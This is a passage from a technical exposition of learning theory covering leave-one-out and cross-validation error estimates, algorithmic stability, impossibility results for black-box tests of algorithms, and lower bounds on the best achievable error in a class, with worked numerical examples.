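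The *leave-one-out estimate*, also called the deleted estimate, uses this stability without setting aside many examples. It removes each example in turn, fits the learner to the other n − 1, and reports the fraction of removed examples that are mislabelled. For the source that picks a whole number from 1 to 10 and labels it 1 if it is at least 7, the sample might be (2, 0), (4, 0), (6, 0), (9, 1). The nearest-neighbour rule fitted to all four examples mislabels only the number 7, so its true error is 0.1. In the leave-one-out test, 2, 4 and 6 each have a nearest neighbour with label 0, so they are labelled correctly. The nearest neighbour of 9 is 6, so 9 is mislabelled and the estimate is 0.25. Four examples are far too few for a stable rule. Without the example 9, the learner labels every number 0 and its true error rises to 0.4.

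Rogers and Wagner (1978), in *A Finite Sample Distribution-Free Performance Bound for Local Discrimination Rules*, studied *k-local* rules, whose decision depends only on the new input and its k nearest examples. They proved the first bound on the leave-one-out estimate for such rules that holds for every source:

average of (estimate − true error)² ≤ (0.25 + 6k)/n + 4k/n².

With one neighbour and 10,000 examples, the right-hand side is about 0.000625, so the typical error of the estimate is at most about 0.025. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that the estimate is off by 0.1 or more is at most about 6%. With five neighbours, the bound on the typical error rises to 0.055.

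*Distribution free inequalities for the deleted and holdout error estimates* (Devroye and Wagner, 1979) replaced the Chebyshev bound with one that falls exponentially as n grows. The exponent depends on k, the accuracy required and, unlike Rogers and Wagner's bound, the number of dimensions. Dimension can matter because a single unusual example can affect more of the leave-one-out tests when there are more dimensions. One example can be the nearest neighbour of at most two others on a line and, without ties, at most five in the plane, but of many more in high dimensions.

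The guarantee is weaker for rules in which distant examples also vote. *Distribution free performance bounds for potential function rules* (Devroye and Wagner, 1979) covers rules that weight each example's vote by a function of its distance from the new input. Its bound on the mean squared error of the leave-one-out estimate is of order 1/√n, compared with 1/n for nearest neighbours. Halving the bound on the estimate's typical error therefore takes sixteen times as much data, rather than four times.

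For learners in general, exponential bounds long seemed to require uniform stability, while weaker and more realistic conditions gave only bounds like Chebyshev's. *An Exponential Efron-Stein Inequality for L_q Stable Learning Rules* (Abou-Moustafa and Szepesvári, 2019) narrowed this gap by proving an exponential bound under a weaker condition that depends on the source of the data.

These positive results do not conflict with the earlier impossibility theorems. The theorem for estimators that use only the fitted function and the sample does not apply, because rerunning the learner on smaller samples requires knowing that the function came from a nearest-neighbour learner. The theorem for known algorithms applies only if we often cannot tell from the sample whether the target suits the learner, and for nearest neighbours we can tell by using the leave-one-out test.

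### What uniform stability adds

Uniform stability allows a simpler estimate, the training error. The theorem in Bousquet and Elisseeff's 2002 paper bounds the gap between training and true loss by a term of order γ√n, plus a sampling term of order 1/√n. If γ is itself about 1/√n, the first term does not shrink however large the sample becomes. Later work reduced it to order γ·log n, and Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen (2026), in *Algorithmic Stability I*, removed the logarithm. They proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is at most a constant times

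γ·log(1/δ) + M·√( log(1/δ) / n ),

where M is the largest possible loss. With γ near 1/√n, the whole bound now shrinks at the same rate as the sampling error of a function fixed in advance. They also proved that no bound based on uniform stability alone can do better by more than a constant factor.

An earlier lower bound shows how the training loss can mislead even when the true loss is known. *A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Liu and Lu, 2020) constructs a learner that must reproduce its input vector. The inputs come in opposite pairs, x and −x, half with length 1 and half with length 2. The learner gives the same output for both members of a pair, a short step from zero towards the member that appears more often in the training sample. A step towards one member is an equal step away from the other, so the average loss over the pair never changes, and the true loss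 is exactly 1.5 for every sample.

The training loss is lower than the true loss because the learner moves towards the examples it has seen. If each step is a tenth of the input's length and no pair occurs twice in the sample, the training loss is about 1.35, which is about 0.15 too low. The learner is still perfectly loss-stable, and an estimator that always answers 1.5 is exactly right. Uniform stability with a small γ limits how far the training loss can be from the true loss, whereas loss stability only ensures that some estimator is accurate, which may not be the training loss.

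### The conditional variance of the error

Loss stability is sufficient for a good estimator but not necessary. Suppose a learner ignores the labels and returns "always 0" when the sample size is even and "always 1" when it is odd. If 90% of inputs have label 0, removing one example changes the true error from 0.1 to 0.9, or from 0.9 to 0.1. The training error is still a good estimate because the returned function doesn't depend on which examples are in the sample.

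An exact condition comes from treating the source as random. Choose a source from a prior, draw a sample S from it and run the learner. Write X for the resulting true error. Given S, the average squared error of an estimate e is

average of (e − X)² given S = Var(X | S) + (e − average of X given S)².

The variance on the right does not depend on e, so the best estimate is the average true error given the sample, which makes the last term zero. Its mean squared error is the average of Var(X | S) over all samples, which is the smallest possible for any estimator.

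Gastpar and colleagues end their 2025 paper with a characterisation based on this conditional variance. As Momeni Hamaneh, Mojahedian and Yassaee (2026) summarise it in *Generalization Bounds via Vector-Valued $L_p$ Correlation $V_\alpha$*, a learner has tight bounds if and only if the variance of its true error given the sample is small. The earlier conversion between mean squared error and failure probability makes this precise, because the average of this variance over samples is the best estimator's mean squared error.

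The variance comes from uncertainty about the source. If the source is known and the learner is deterministic, the sample determines the true error and the variance is zero. The size of the variance therefore depends on the collection of sources considered and the prior over them.

Two examples show that this variance has little to do with how well a learner performs. In the example with three-bit parities, the sample (110, 1), (001, 0) left two targets equally likely, with true errors of 0 and 1/2. The average is 1/4 and the variance is

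½·(0 − ¼)² + ½·(½ − ¼)² = 1/16,

so the standard deviation is 1/4.

Suppose an interpolating learner receives 500 random draws from 1,000 inputs, and every binary labelling is equally likely to be the target. If the sample contains 393 different inputs, the learner mislabels each of the other 607 independently with probability 1/2. The true error then has mean 607/2,000, or about 0.30, and standard deviation √607/2,000, or about 0.012.

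| Learner and sample | Average true error | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off learner, sample (2, 0), (4, 0), (9, 1) | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Parity learner, sample (110, 1), (001, 0) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Interpolating learner, 393 of 1,000 inputs seen | 0.30 | 0.012 |

The interpolating learner has the highest average error, but its error is by far the easiest to estimate. The parity learner's error is hard to estimate because the learner is right half the time and nobody can tell when.

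The figure of 0.012 depends on the uniform prior, but the error of some interpolating learners is easy to estimate without it. Suppose the learner memorises its examples and labels every other input 0. When an example is left out, the learner mislabels it only if its input occurs once in the full sample and has label 1. The leave-one-out estimate is therefore the fraction of examples that meet both conditions. This estimate goes back to Good's work on unseen species.

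About 61% of the 500 draws are inputs that occur only once in the sample. If the target labels half of the inputs 1, the leave-one-out estimate and the true error both average about 0.30. If it labels a tenth of them 1, both average about 0.06. If it labels them all 0, both are exactly 0. An estimator with access to this learner's default labels can therefore detect when they match the target. No estimator can reliably do so from the fitted function and the sample alone, by the exchange argument.

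Momeni Hamaneh and colleagues bound the average gap between training and true error using a different variance, which measures how much the probability of returning each function varies from sample to sample. This variance is large for the learner that uses its sample as a pseudo-random seed. That learner's training error is 0, a poor estimate of its true error of about 0.25, although always estimating the true error as 0.25 works well.

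In their November 2025 slides, Gastpar and colleagues still list it as an open question whether a single quantity is both necessary and sufficient for a tight bound. The conditional variance is nearly such a quantity when there is a prior over sources, but calculating it requires a posterior over sources. A property of the learner that is easier to check would be more useful.

### Testing a learner for stability

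For some learners, such as nearest neighbours and *ridge regression* (linear regression that penalises large coefficients), researchers can prove stability from the definition. Many modern training procedures are too complicated for such proofs. Kim and Barber therefore asked whether a *black-box test*, which can run a learner on any data but can't inspect its code, could establish prediction stability. They required the test to be valid without assumptions, meaning that it certifies an unstable learner with probability at most α, whatever the learner and the source.

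One such test divides the labelled data into separate samples of size n. It trains the learner twice on each sample, with and without the last example, and compares the two predictions on a new unlabelled input. To certify at significance level α = 0.05 that predictions change at most 5% of the time, the test needs at least 59 samples, even if it finds no changes, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just below 0.05. For a learner that trains on 10,000 examples, that is 590,000 labelled examples. Anyone with that many could train on 10,000 and measure the true error directly on the rest, so the test uses far more data than stability would save.

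A cleverer test can't avoid this requirement when inputs are real numbers. We can take a learner that is perfectly stable on some source and alter both. The new source produces one particular number x* just often enough that a sample of size n contains it with probability slightly above δ. The new learner behaves like the old one unless its sample contains x*. Its predictions then depend on whether the sample size is odd or even, which makes it unstable.

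A test with N examples encounters no x* with probability about (1 − δ)^(N/n). It has essentially no chance of guessing x* among infinitely many numbers, so it then gets the same results as it would with the stable learner. Its probability of certifying the stable learner, known as its *power*, must therefore satisfy

power · (1 − δ)^(N/n) ≤ α.

When the test has only the n training examples and α and δ are both 0.05, its power is at most about 0.053. It would therefore pass a perfectly stable learner at most about 5.3% of the time, barely more than the 5% allowed for an unstable one. The same construction applies to tests of loss stability if the altered learner reverses all its labels when x* is present and the sample size is even. The reversal would raise a true error of 0.1, for example, to 0.9.

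Luo and Barber (2024), in *Is Algorithmic Stability Testable?*, extended these results to finite data and limited computing. Kim and Barber's theorem requires infinitely many possible inputs or labels, but it allows a test to run the learner infinitely often. Luo and Barber instead give the test a budget B, the total number of training examples it can use over all runs. For tests that must be valid for randomised learners too, they proved that

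power ≤ α · ( (1 − δ*) / (1 − δ) )^(B/n),

where δ* is the actual probability that a prediction changes by more than ε. With a perfectly stable learner and α and δ still 0.05, the power is at most 0.08 after ten full-size training runs and 0.23 after thirty. This limit applies however much data the test has. A similar limit holds for deterministic learners if no single example has a probability of 0.2 or more.

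The test also needs many times n labelled examples if the number of possible labels is much larger than B, and many times n inputs, which can be unlabelled, if the number of possible inputs is much larger than B. With two labels and plentiful unlabelled inputs, neither requirement rules out a useful test.

When the data can take only finitely many values, exhaustive search may also be possible. With three-bit inputs and two labels, there are 256 ordered samples of size two, and a computer can run a deterministic learner on all of them. There are more than a trillion samples of size ten. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 256⁷⁸⁴ possible values, so the set of images is infinite for practical purposes. Luo and Barber conclude that, when data are limited, exhaustive search is essentially the only method of certifying stability that is valid for every learner and source.

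These theorems apply when the tester knows nothing about the learner. A tester who can read the code of a nearest-neighbour program can see that it contains no hidden trigger. Engineers can also make a learner more stable by running it on many random parts of the sample and averaging the results. This technique, called *subsampling*, gives each run fewer examples to learn from.

### When interpolating networks are stable

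For neural networks, the remaining option is to prove stability from properties of the network and its data. Earlier proofs for stochastic gradient descent usually become uninformative when the number of training steps far exceeds the number of examples, which is also when large networks are expected to fit their sample exactly. *Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks* avoids this problem by studying the network that fits the sample with the smallest weights, regardless of the training steps.

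Its main theorem shows that a network's output is stable if its early layers are stable and the next layer's weight matrix is close to rank one, so that this layer passes on little more than a single number. The paper also constructs a network without such a layer, whose early layers are stable but whose final output changes by more than a fixed amount when one training example is replaced.

The theorem assumes that the early layers are stable, and the near-rank-one layer is an assumption based on other studies of trained networks. The theorem also assumes that some network of the same width, with weight matrices of norm at most B, can fit the data however large the sample becomes. The paper includes experiments in support of its conjecture that trained networks often have this structure.

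The guarantee can also be very loose. If the kth weight matrix in a network of L layers is exactly rank one, the theorem guarantees only that a change of ε in the layers before it changes the output by at most the order of B^(2L−k+1)·ε. With ten layers, B = 2 and k = 2, the factor multiplying ε is 2¹⁹, or 524,288. If ε is 1/√n for a sample of n examples, the sample must contain more than 270 billion examples before the product falls below 1, the magnitude of the correct outputs, which are +1 and −1. The factor is smaller when the rank-one layer comes later. With k = 9, the last position the theorem covers in such a network, it is 2¹², or 4,096, and the product falls below 1 at about 17 million examples.

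*A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* (2026) calculates a certificate from how sensitive the learned function is to its data during training. A small certificate implies that the network generalizes. In experiments, the certificate's growth predicted differences in generalization between optimisers, step sizes and altered data sets. But the paper proves that some interpolating learners have a low true error without this kind of stability.

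Such learners may still be loss-stable. If a learner's true error is below 0.02 both with and without 1,000 of its training examples, removing them changes the loss by less than 0.02, even if many of the mistakes are now on different inputs. But this can't serve as a certificate, because using it requires already knowing that the error is low.

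## The error of a model, of an algorithm and of the best model in a class

The limits described so far concern the true error of one fitted function. Researchers often have other questions, such as whether a learning algorithm suits a kind of data, or whether any function in a class could do well. The answers depend on different quantities, which can be hard to estimate even with plenty of held-out data.

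### Three errors in one example

The source in the earlier example picks a whole number from 1 to 10 and labels it 1 if it is 7 or more. A learner receives three examples and returns the smallest cut-off that fits them. It returns the cut-off 2 from the sample (1, 0), (8, 1), (9, 1). This cut-off mislabels the numbers 2 to 6, so the true error is 0.5.

Other samples lead to other functions. If the number 6 is in the sample, the learner returns the target and its true error is 0. If all three numbers are 7 or more, it returns the cut-off 1 and its true error is 0.6. To find the average over all samples of size three, note that the learner mislabels 6 if 6 is not in the sample, which has probability 0.9³. It mislabels 5 if neither 5 nor 6 is in the sample, which has probability 0.8³, and so on down to 1. The average is

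(0.9³ + 0.8³ + 0.7³ + 0.6³ + 0.5³ + 0.4³) / 10 ≈ 0.199.

The lowest error in the class of eleven cut-offs is 0, because the class contains the target. If the source flipped one label in twenty at random, the lowest error would be 0.05.

| Quantity | Value here | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Error of the fitted function, L_D(A(S)) | 0.5 | How often will this function be wrong? |
| Average error of the algorithm, L_n(A), over samples of size n | 0.199 | Does this learner usually do well with n examples? |
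| Lowest error in the class, L*(H) | 0 | Could any function in this class do well? |

Held-out data give a direct estimate of the model's error only. *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance* (Luo and Barber, 2024) observes that researchers often treat the model's error and the algorithm's error as interchangeable. For instance, a paper may state that logistic regression performs well on a problem when the test covered only one function that logistic regression produced from one data set. In the example above, such a test would suggest that the learner does no better than guessing.

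### Testing an algorithm by running it

Suppose someone has N labelled examples and wants evidence that L_n(A), the average error of a learner A at sample size n, is below a threshold τ. Luo and Barber ask what a black-box test, like the earlier ones for stability, can achieve. Such a test can run the learner any finite number of times on real, altered or simulated data and examine every fitted function in full. It then either certifies that L_n(A) is below τ or does not certify it.

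Validity and power have the same meanings as for the stability tests, with α as the limit on the probability of a wrong certificate. Luo and Barber proved that, if there are infinitely many possible examples, every valid black-box test satisfies

power ≤ α · ( (M − L_n(A)) / (M − τ) )^(N/n),

where M is the largest error that any function has on the source. The exact theorem replaces τ with τ·(1 + (1/α − 1)/N), which makes almost no difference when N is large.

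Let α = 0.05 and τ = 0.1. If the labels are noiseless, M is 1, because a function that reverses every label of the target is always wrong. These values give the following limits on power.

| Data available, as a multiple of n | Learner with average error 0.05 | Learner with average error 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.056 | 0.062 |
| 10 | 0.086 | 0.14 |
| 28 | 0.23 | 0.96 |
| 50 | 0.75 | no limit |

If a test is allowed a 5% chance of passing a learner that just misses the threshold, then with a dataset twice the training size it passes even a perfect learner only about 6% of the time. But the same data are ample for judging one fitted function. With 20,000 examples, one can train on 10,000 and use the rest to measure that function's true error to within 0.014 at 95% confidence.

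A crude test comes close to the limit. It divides the data into batches of n + 1 examples, trains on n examples from each batch and tests the result on the remaining one. With two batches, a learner whose average error is 0.1 gets both test examples right with probability 0.81. To keep false certificates at 5%, the test can therefore certify only about 6.2% of the learners that get both right. A learner with average error 0.05 gets both right with probability 0.9025, so it passes with probability 0.056. More elaborate resampling can't improve on this. In this example, the crude test matches the limit for up to 28 batches. With fifty batches, its power is about 0.33, well below the limit of 0.75, so a better test may exist.

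Testing the learner at a smaller sample size would raise the ratio N/n. One could split 20,000 examples into fifty batches of about 400. But most learners do worse with 400 examples than with 10,000, so the test might fail to certify a learner that does very well at the full sample size.

Comparing two learners is about as hard as evaluating one. If their average errors are 0.05 and 0.1 and N is twice n, a test that is valid for every pair of learners has a power (the chance of correctly declaring the first learner better) of about 0.055. For losses with no upper limit, such as squared error on unrestricted numbers, the power can't exceed α however much data there is.

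### The rare example in the proof

The proof changes the learner and the source together, as Kim and Barber's proof about tests of stability does. It again relies on a rare example, z*, that the test has almost no chance of finding.

The altered source produces z* with a small probability c, and the altered learner returns the worst possible function, with error M, whenever z* is in its training set. Its average error is therefore approximately

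(1 − c)ⁿ · L_n(A) + (1 − (1 − c)ⁿ) · M.

In the numerical example, the altered learner's average error reaches the threshold of 0.1 when (1 − c)ⁿ is about 0.947. Its error is then 1 for 5.3% of training sets and 0.05 for the others. A valid test can certify this learner at most 5% of the time.

The N available examples leave out z* with probability (1 − c)^N, and the test then almost certainly can't distinguish the two learners, so

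power · (1 − c)^N ≤ α.

When N = 2n, (1 − c)^N is 0.947², or about 0.90, so the power is at most 0.05/0.90, or about 0.056. When N = 50n, (1 − c)^N is about 0.067, so the power is at most about 0.75.

The same alteration does not invalidate a test of one fitted function. If z* was in the training set, the function is bad and the held-out data will show it; otherwise, the function is as good as it appears. Only the average error depends on the functions that other training sets would have produced.

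### Why moderate stability does not help

If a learner's functions hardly varied from one training set to another, testing one of them would be enough to estimate the algorithm's average error, L_n(A). Luo and Barber quantify this using hypothesis stability, described in the previous section. Let γ be the average change in loss on a new example when one example is removed from the training set. For a deterministic learner, the fitted function's true error differs from L_n(A) by at most 2nγ on average. With n = 10,000 and γ = 0.000001, that is at most 0.02, so the held-out error of a single function is also a good estimate of L_n(A).

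Assuming somewhat less stability gives no advantage. If a test must be valid for all learners with γ up to 2/n, its power has the same limit as before, because the altered learner is itself quite stable. When n is 10,000, the rare example z* has a probability of about 0.0000054 per draw. Removing a given training example makes the altered learner behave differently only if that example is z*, so the alteration adds at most 0.0000054 to the average change in loss. An assumption that allows an average change of 2/n, which is 0.0002 here, doesn't exclude the altered learner.

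This is compatible with the earlier finding that loss stability makes a fitted function's error easy to estimate. Under that guarantee, the estimate can still fail on a small share of training sets. The altered learner fails only on training sets within that share, but those failures account for half of its average error.

### Whether the altered learner is too artificial

No one writes a training program that ruins its output when it encounters one particular example. As with the stability tests, someone who has read the code may be able to rule this out. Luo and Barber also say that estimating the average error of a simple method such as nearest neighbours is relatively straightforward. But anyone who trusts a black-box test with little data relies on some belief about the learner.

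Part of the difficulty doesn't depend on artificial examples. If a learner fails on 5% of training sets for any reason, two independent training sets will both look fine about 90% of the time. With the rare example, resampling also can't expose the problem. A tester could find failures caused by an unlucky random seed by rerunning the learner with other seeds on the same data. If extreme values in the data caused the failures, as when one outlier distorts a least-squares fit, a tester could insert artificial outliers and observe the result. The theorem describes failures whose cause is neither in the data nor in anything the tester thinks to try.

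The altered learner also returns a function that is wrong about everything, which may seem unrealistic. If we know that the learner never does worse than chance, an error of 0.5, the same construction uses a function with that error. The limit on power is then 0.063 when N is twice n, and it disappears when N reaches about 25 times n, compared with 55 times n before.

In the lecture slides *Evaluating algorithms and model classes*, Barber lists several ways around the result as open questions: restricting the kinds of algorithm, averaging each algorithm over many random parts of its data, and defining performance differently. One alternative definition is the median error over training sets. To push the median above the threshold, the rare example would have to appear in half of all training sets, and the limit on power would become α·2^(N/n). With α = 0.05, that limit is 0.2 when N is twice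 n, and it reaches 1, where it no longer restricts power, when N is a little over four times n.

### What cross-validation estimates

People usually estimate error with *K-fold cross-validation*. They divide the n examples into K equal parts called folds, train on all but one, test on the one left out, and repeat for each fold. The estimate is the average of the n losses. When K equals n, this is the leave-one-out estimate.

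K-fold cross-validation tests each function on examples that were not used to train it, so its estimate is *unbiased*, meaning correct on average, for the algorithm's average error when trained on n − n/K examples. With 1,000 examples and ten folds, it estimates the average error of functions trained on 900 examples. Most users want the error of the specific function they trained on all 1,000.

Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, studied how closely the cross-validation estimate tracks the fitted function's true error in ordinary least squares regression. If the true relationship is linear and the noise is Gaussian with constant variance, the estimate is statistically independent of that error, given the inputs.

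Cross-validation can give the same estimate for two models with different true errors. Suppose the labels are numbers with mean 5 and variance 4, and the learner predicts the average of the labels in its sample. If the sample is 4, 5, 6, it predicts 5, and its true squared error is 4, the variance of the labels. If the sample is 6, 7, 8, it predicts 7, and its true squared error is 4 + 2² = 8. In both cases, leaving out each label in turn gives squared errors of 2.25, 0 and 2.25, with an average of 1.5. The estimate is the same because it depends here only on how spread out the sample's labels are, while the model's true error depends on their average.

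Adding a linear function of the inputs to the labels adds the same function to every refitted model, so the cross-validation errors do not change. The estimate therefore depends only on the residuals (the labels minus the fitted values). With fixed inputs and Gaussian noise, the residuals are independent of the fitted coefficients. The true error depends only on those coefficients, so the estimate is independent of the true error. Bates and colleagues show that the same holds for bootstrap estimates, for Mallows's C_p (which adds a penalty to the training error), and for splitting the data once and then refitting on all of it.

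Cross-validation can still be a reasonable estimate of the fitted function's error. If the number of inputs stays fixed while the sample grows, the fitted function's error and the average error become so close that the difference hardly matters. If the number of inputs grows in proportion to the sample, the fitted function's error varies around its average by an amount of order 1/√n, and cross-validation gives almost no information about that variation. The proof covers only least squares, although earlier authors had observed a weak relationship for other methods.

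### The variance of a cross-validation estimate

The usual way to compute an estimate's margin of error treats the n losses as independent. In one simulation, Bates and colleagues used 90 examples with 1,000 inputs each, and only four of the inputs affected the label. Intervals meant to contain the true error 90% of the time missed it 31% of the time, and would have had to be about 1.6 times as wide to reach 90%.

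The losses are dependent because the folds share data. Losses in the same fold come from the same fitted function. Losses in different folds come from functions with overlapping training sets, and each fold is also part of the training data for the others. Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, showed that only three numbers matter: the variance σ² of one loss, the covariance ω of two losses in the same fold, and the covariance κ of two losses in different folds. If each fold has m examples, the variance of the estimate is

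(1/n)·σ² + ((m − 1)/n)·ω + ((n − m)/n)·κ.

With 100 examples in ten folds, the weights are 0.01, 0.09 and 0.90. The usual formula includes only the first term, 0.01σ². If κ is 1% of σ², the last term is 0.009σ², which alone nearly doubles the variance given by that formula.

No formula based on the n losses from one run can estimate this variance without bias for every source. Bengio and Grandvalet show that such a formula would have to be a weighted sum of products of two losses. The average square of a loss has expected value σ² + μ², where μ is the mean loss. The average product of two losses has expected value ω + μ² within a fold and κ + μ² between folds. To get the σ², ω and κ terms right, the weights on these three averages must be 1/n, (m − 1)/n and (n − m)/n. These weights add up to 1, but they would have to add up to zero for the unknown μ² to cancel.

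Repeating cross-validation with different folds doesn't solve the problem, because all the repetitions use the same examples. In Bengio and Grandvalet's linear regression experiments on data with outliers, κ contributed about as much to the variance as σ² did, even with 20 examples per fitted coefficient.

The theorem doesn't rule out methods that use more than the losses from one run. Bates and colleagues proposed *nested cross-validation*, which runs further rounds of cross-validation inside the training folds and compares their estimates with the errors on the fold left out. It estimates the mean squared distance between the cross-validation estimate and the fitted function's true error, instead of the variance alone. In many of their experiments, the resulting intervals had close to the intended coverage where ordinary ones failed, but this is evidence only about the sources and learners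 they tested. Nested cross-validation is still a black-box method, so Luo and Barber's limit on guarantees for an algorithm's average error applies to it too.

### A lower bound on the best error in a class

If a fitted function does badly on held-out data, its user needs to know whether to collect more examples or switch to another class of functions. The choice depends on L*(H), the lowest error in the class H. The held-out error of any function in H provides an upper bound on L*(H), but a lower bound is harder to get because it has to hold for every function in H at once.

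When no function in the class fits the sample perfectly, the sample gives a lower bound on L*(H). The smallest training error in the class can't exceed the training error of the function with the lowest true error, so its average over samples is at most L*(H). *Are all models wrong?* (Müller, Luo and Barber, 2025) turns this into a bound that is valid for every source. For example, if every function in the class mislabels at least 20% of 1,000 examples, then L*(H) is at least 0.167, with 95% confidence.

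If some function in the class fits the sample perfectly, this bound is zero. A perfect fit might mean that the class contains an excellent function, or only that the class is large enough to fit anything. Let N now stand for the largest number of examples from the source that the class can always fit without a mistake. Müller and colleagues proved that any procedure whose lower bounds are valid for every source, with failure probability α, satisfies

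P( lower bound > 0 ) ≤ α + n²/2N.

A procedure that ignores the data and returns a positive bound at random with probability α is also valid, so a useful procedure has to return a correct positive bound, when one exists, with probability much greater than α.

Suppose the inputs are random real numbers and each label is a fair coin toss, so that every function has a true error of 0.5. Suppose also that a class of large networks can always fit 10 million such examples, and that the sample contains 1,000. With α = 0.05, the probability of a positive lower bound is at most 0.05 + 1,000²/20,000,000 = 0.10. At least 90% of the time, the procedure can't rule out that some network in the class is perfect, although none does better than guessing.

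The proof replaces the source with a finite list of N examples drawn from it. A second source then picks from this list uniformly at random, with replacement. Some function in the class fits the whole list, so the lowest error on the second source is 0, and a valid procedure reports a positive bound there with probability at most α. A sample of n draws from the list is distributed exactly like a sample from the original source unless it contains the same entry twice. The chance of a repeat is less than n²/(2N), by the birthday-problem calculation.

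The theorem is weaker for large samples because of the n². With a million training examples, the class would have to fit 10 trillion examples to give the same limit of 0.10. Müller and colleagues show with two examples that the answer depends on the class when N is between n and about n². Both use numerical labels and squared error, and the figures below are for 1,000 training examples with α = 0.05.

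| Class | Examples it can always fit | Probability of a positive lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Functions with at most 100,000 different values | At least 100,000 | 1, for a suitable procedure |
| Linear functions of 100,000 Gaussian inputs | 100,000 | At most 0.10, for any procedure |

The first class includes large decision trees. The best function in it very probably predicts the same value for two of the 1,000 inputs. If no two labels are equal, that function must be wrong about at least one of the two. This proves that the lowest error is above zero, but the bound is weak. With normally distributed labels, it is typically less than a trillionth of their variance. It becomes informative only when the number of distinct values a function can predict is not much larger than the sample. The argument doesn't work for linear functions, because their predicted values needn't coincide.

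### Assumptions that make the lowest error estimable

The *Bayes error* is the lowest error that any function can have on a source. Antos, Devroye and Györfi proved in *Lower bounds for Bayes error estimation* (1999) that no estimate of the Bayes error has a guaranteed rate of convergence without further conditions on the source, even if the inputs are whole numbers and the labels are 0 or 1.

The shared-birthday calculation shows why the Bayes error is hard to estimate from a finite sample. Suppose a source picks whole numbers from 1 to a billion uniformly at random. In one version, each number has a fixed, arbitrary label, so the Bayes error is 0. In the other, a new coin toss labels each draw, so the Bayes error is 0.5. Only a repeated number could distinguish the two versions, and the probability that 1,000 examples contain one is below 0.0005. A larger sample would make a repeat more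 likely, but a large enough range of numbers would make it unlikely again.

If similar inputs tend to have similar labels, neighbouring inputs can take the place of repeated ones. *Two-Sided Exponential Concentration Bounds for Bayes Error Rate and Shannon Entropy* assumes Lipschitz continuity, which limits how fast the probabilities can change between inputs. The error of its estimate then falls roughly as n^(−1/4), so halving that error takes about sixteen times as many examples.

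Kong and Valiant (2018), in *Estimating Learnability in the Sublinear Data Regime*, show that under certain assumptions, about √d examples are enough to estimate the squared error of the best linear function of d inputs, although finding a good linear function generally takes a number of examples proportional to d. They suggest using such estimates to decide which data are worth collecting. With 20,000 genes per patient, for example, data from a few hundred patients might be enough to estimate how much of the risk of a disease a linear function of the genes could explain, but not to find that function.

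The calculation uses pairs of examples. Suppose the inputs have mean zero and variance 1 and are uncorrelated with each other, and the label y also has mean zero and variance 1. Let β be the list of coefficients of the best linear function. For two different examples i and j, the product

y_i · y_j · (x_i · x_j)

has expected value ‖β‖², which is the share of the label's variance that the best linear function explains. The lowest squared error is therefore 1 − ‖β‖². Each product is very noisy, with a standard deviation of about √d when the labels are unrelated to the inputs. But n examples form about n²/2 pairs, and averaging over them reduces the standard deviation to about √(2d)/n. The labels don't have to be a linear function plus noise, though the method does need a limit on how extreme the data can be.

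This seems to contradict the result of Müller and colleagues for linear functions. Suppose there are a million independent Gaussian inputs, 20,000 examples, and labels that are pure noise. Averaging over pairs gives an estimate of 1 for the lowest squared error, with a standard deviation of about 0.07, so the estimate is clearly above zero. Yet any procedure that is valid for every source, with α = 0.05, reports a positive lower bound at most about 12% of the time.

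Kong and Valiant, by contrast, assume that the *covariance* of the inputs is known, meaning how much the inputs vary in each direction. Without that knowledge, a perfect linear relationship can lie along a direction in which the inputs barely vary. If their standard deviation in some direction is 0.001, a coefficient of 1,000 produces labels with variance 1. With 20,000 examples in a million dimensions, nobody can find such a direction or rule it out. A sample from such a source can look almost exactly like one with random labels, and a procedure that is valid for every source has to allow for it. Kong and Valiant also prove that, with no assumption on the covariance or the size of the coefficients, distinguishing a perfect linear relationship from pure noise takes a number of examples proportional to the dimension d.

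If the covariance is unknown, about d^(1−√ε) labelled examples are still enough to estimate the noise to within a constant times ε, provided that the labels are a linear function of the inputs plus independent noise and that neither the inputs' variance nor the coefficients can be very large. This is only slightly less than d when ε is small. The covariance can also be estimated from unlabelled inputs, because it doesn't depend on the labels. Estimating it to relative accuracy ε takes on the order of d/ε² unlabelled inputs if extreme values are rare enough. When d is a million and ε is 0.1, that is on the order of 100 million unlabelled inputs, while the number of labelled examples can stay in the tens of thousands.

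## Error guarantees computed from training data

A learner can use its training sample alone to compute a *certificate*, an upper bound on its function's true error with a stated probability of being wrong. The certificate relies on limits on which functions the learner may choose, or preferences among them, that someone fixed before seeing the data. Testing on held-out examples is simpler but leaves fewer examples to learn from.

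### Learners that bound their own error

A self-bounding learning algorithm outputs a function together with a reliable upper bound on that function's error. Yoav Freund proposed such algorithms in 1998 and defines them in *Self bounding learning algorithms* (Freund, 2000). His method counts only the functions that the learner could have returned on typical samples from the same source, which may be far fewer than all the functions in its class.

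Suppose a learner tries 1,000 simple rules on 10,000 examples and returns the rule with the fewest mistakes. A bound that covers all 1,000 rules adds a margin of about 0.022 to the training error, at 95% confidence. Now suppose the best rule has a training error of 0.10 and every other rule has at least 0.20. With probability 97.5%, all the training errors are within 0.024 of the true errors. In that case, the best rule's true error is more than 0.05 below any other's, so any other sample with training errors this accurate would have led to the same choice. The returned rule then depends only on the data source, and Hoeffding's inequality applies to it as it would to a rule fixed in advance. Allowing the remaining 2.5% chance of failure for that step gives a margin of about 0.014.

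Freund's main example is a decision tree, which a learner builds one split at a time. If one split is clearly best at every step, the bound has to cover a single tree instead of every tree of that depth. In general, the method has to follow every path the learner might have taken if its measurements had been slightly different, which can take exponentially longer than the learning itself. Freund gave a faster version for algorithms that improve a model by small local changes. *Microchoice Bounds and Self Bounding Learning Algorithms*, by Langford and Blum, gives bounds that take less computation for learners that make a sequence of choices. If a learner makes ten choices with eight options each, the bound has to cover 8¹⁰ possible results, whose natural logarithm is only about 21.

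### The PAC-Bayes bound

Most certificates for neural networks use the PAC-Bayes bounds described earlier, which compare the learner's distribution Q over functions with a prior P. The version that current work relies on states that, with probability at least 1 − δ over samples of size n, every distribution Q over functions satisfies

kl( L_S(Q) ‖ L_D(Q) ) ≤ ( D(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ) ) / n.

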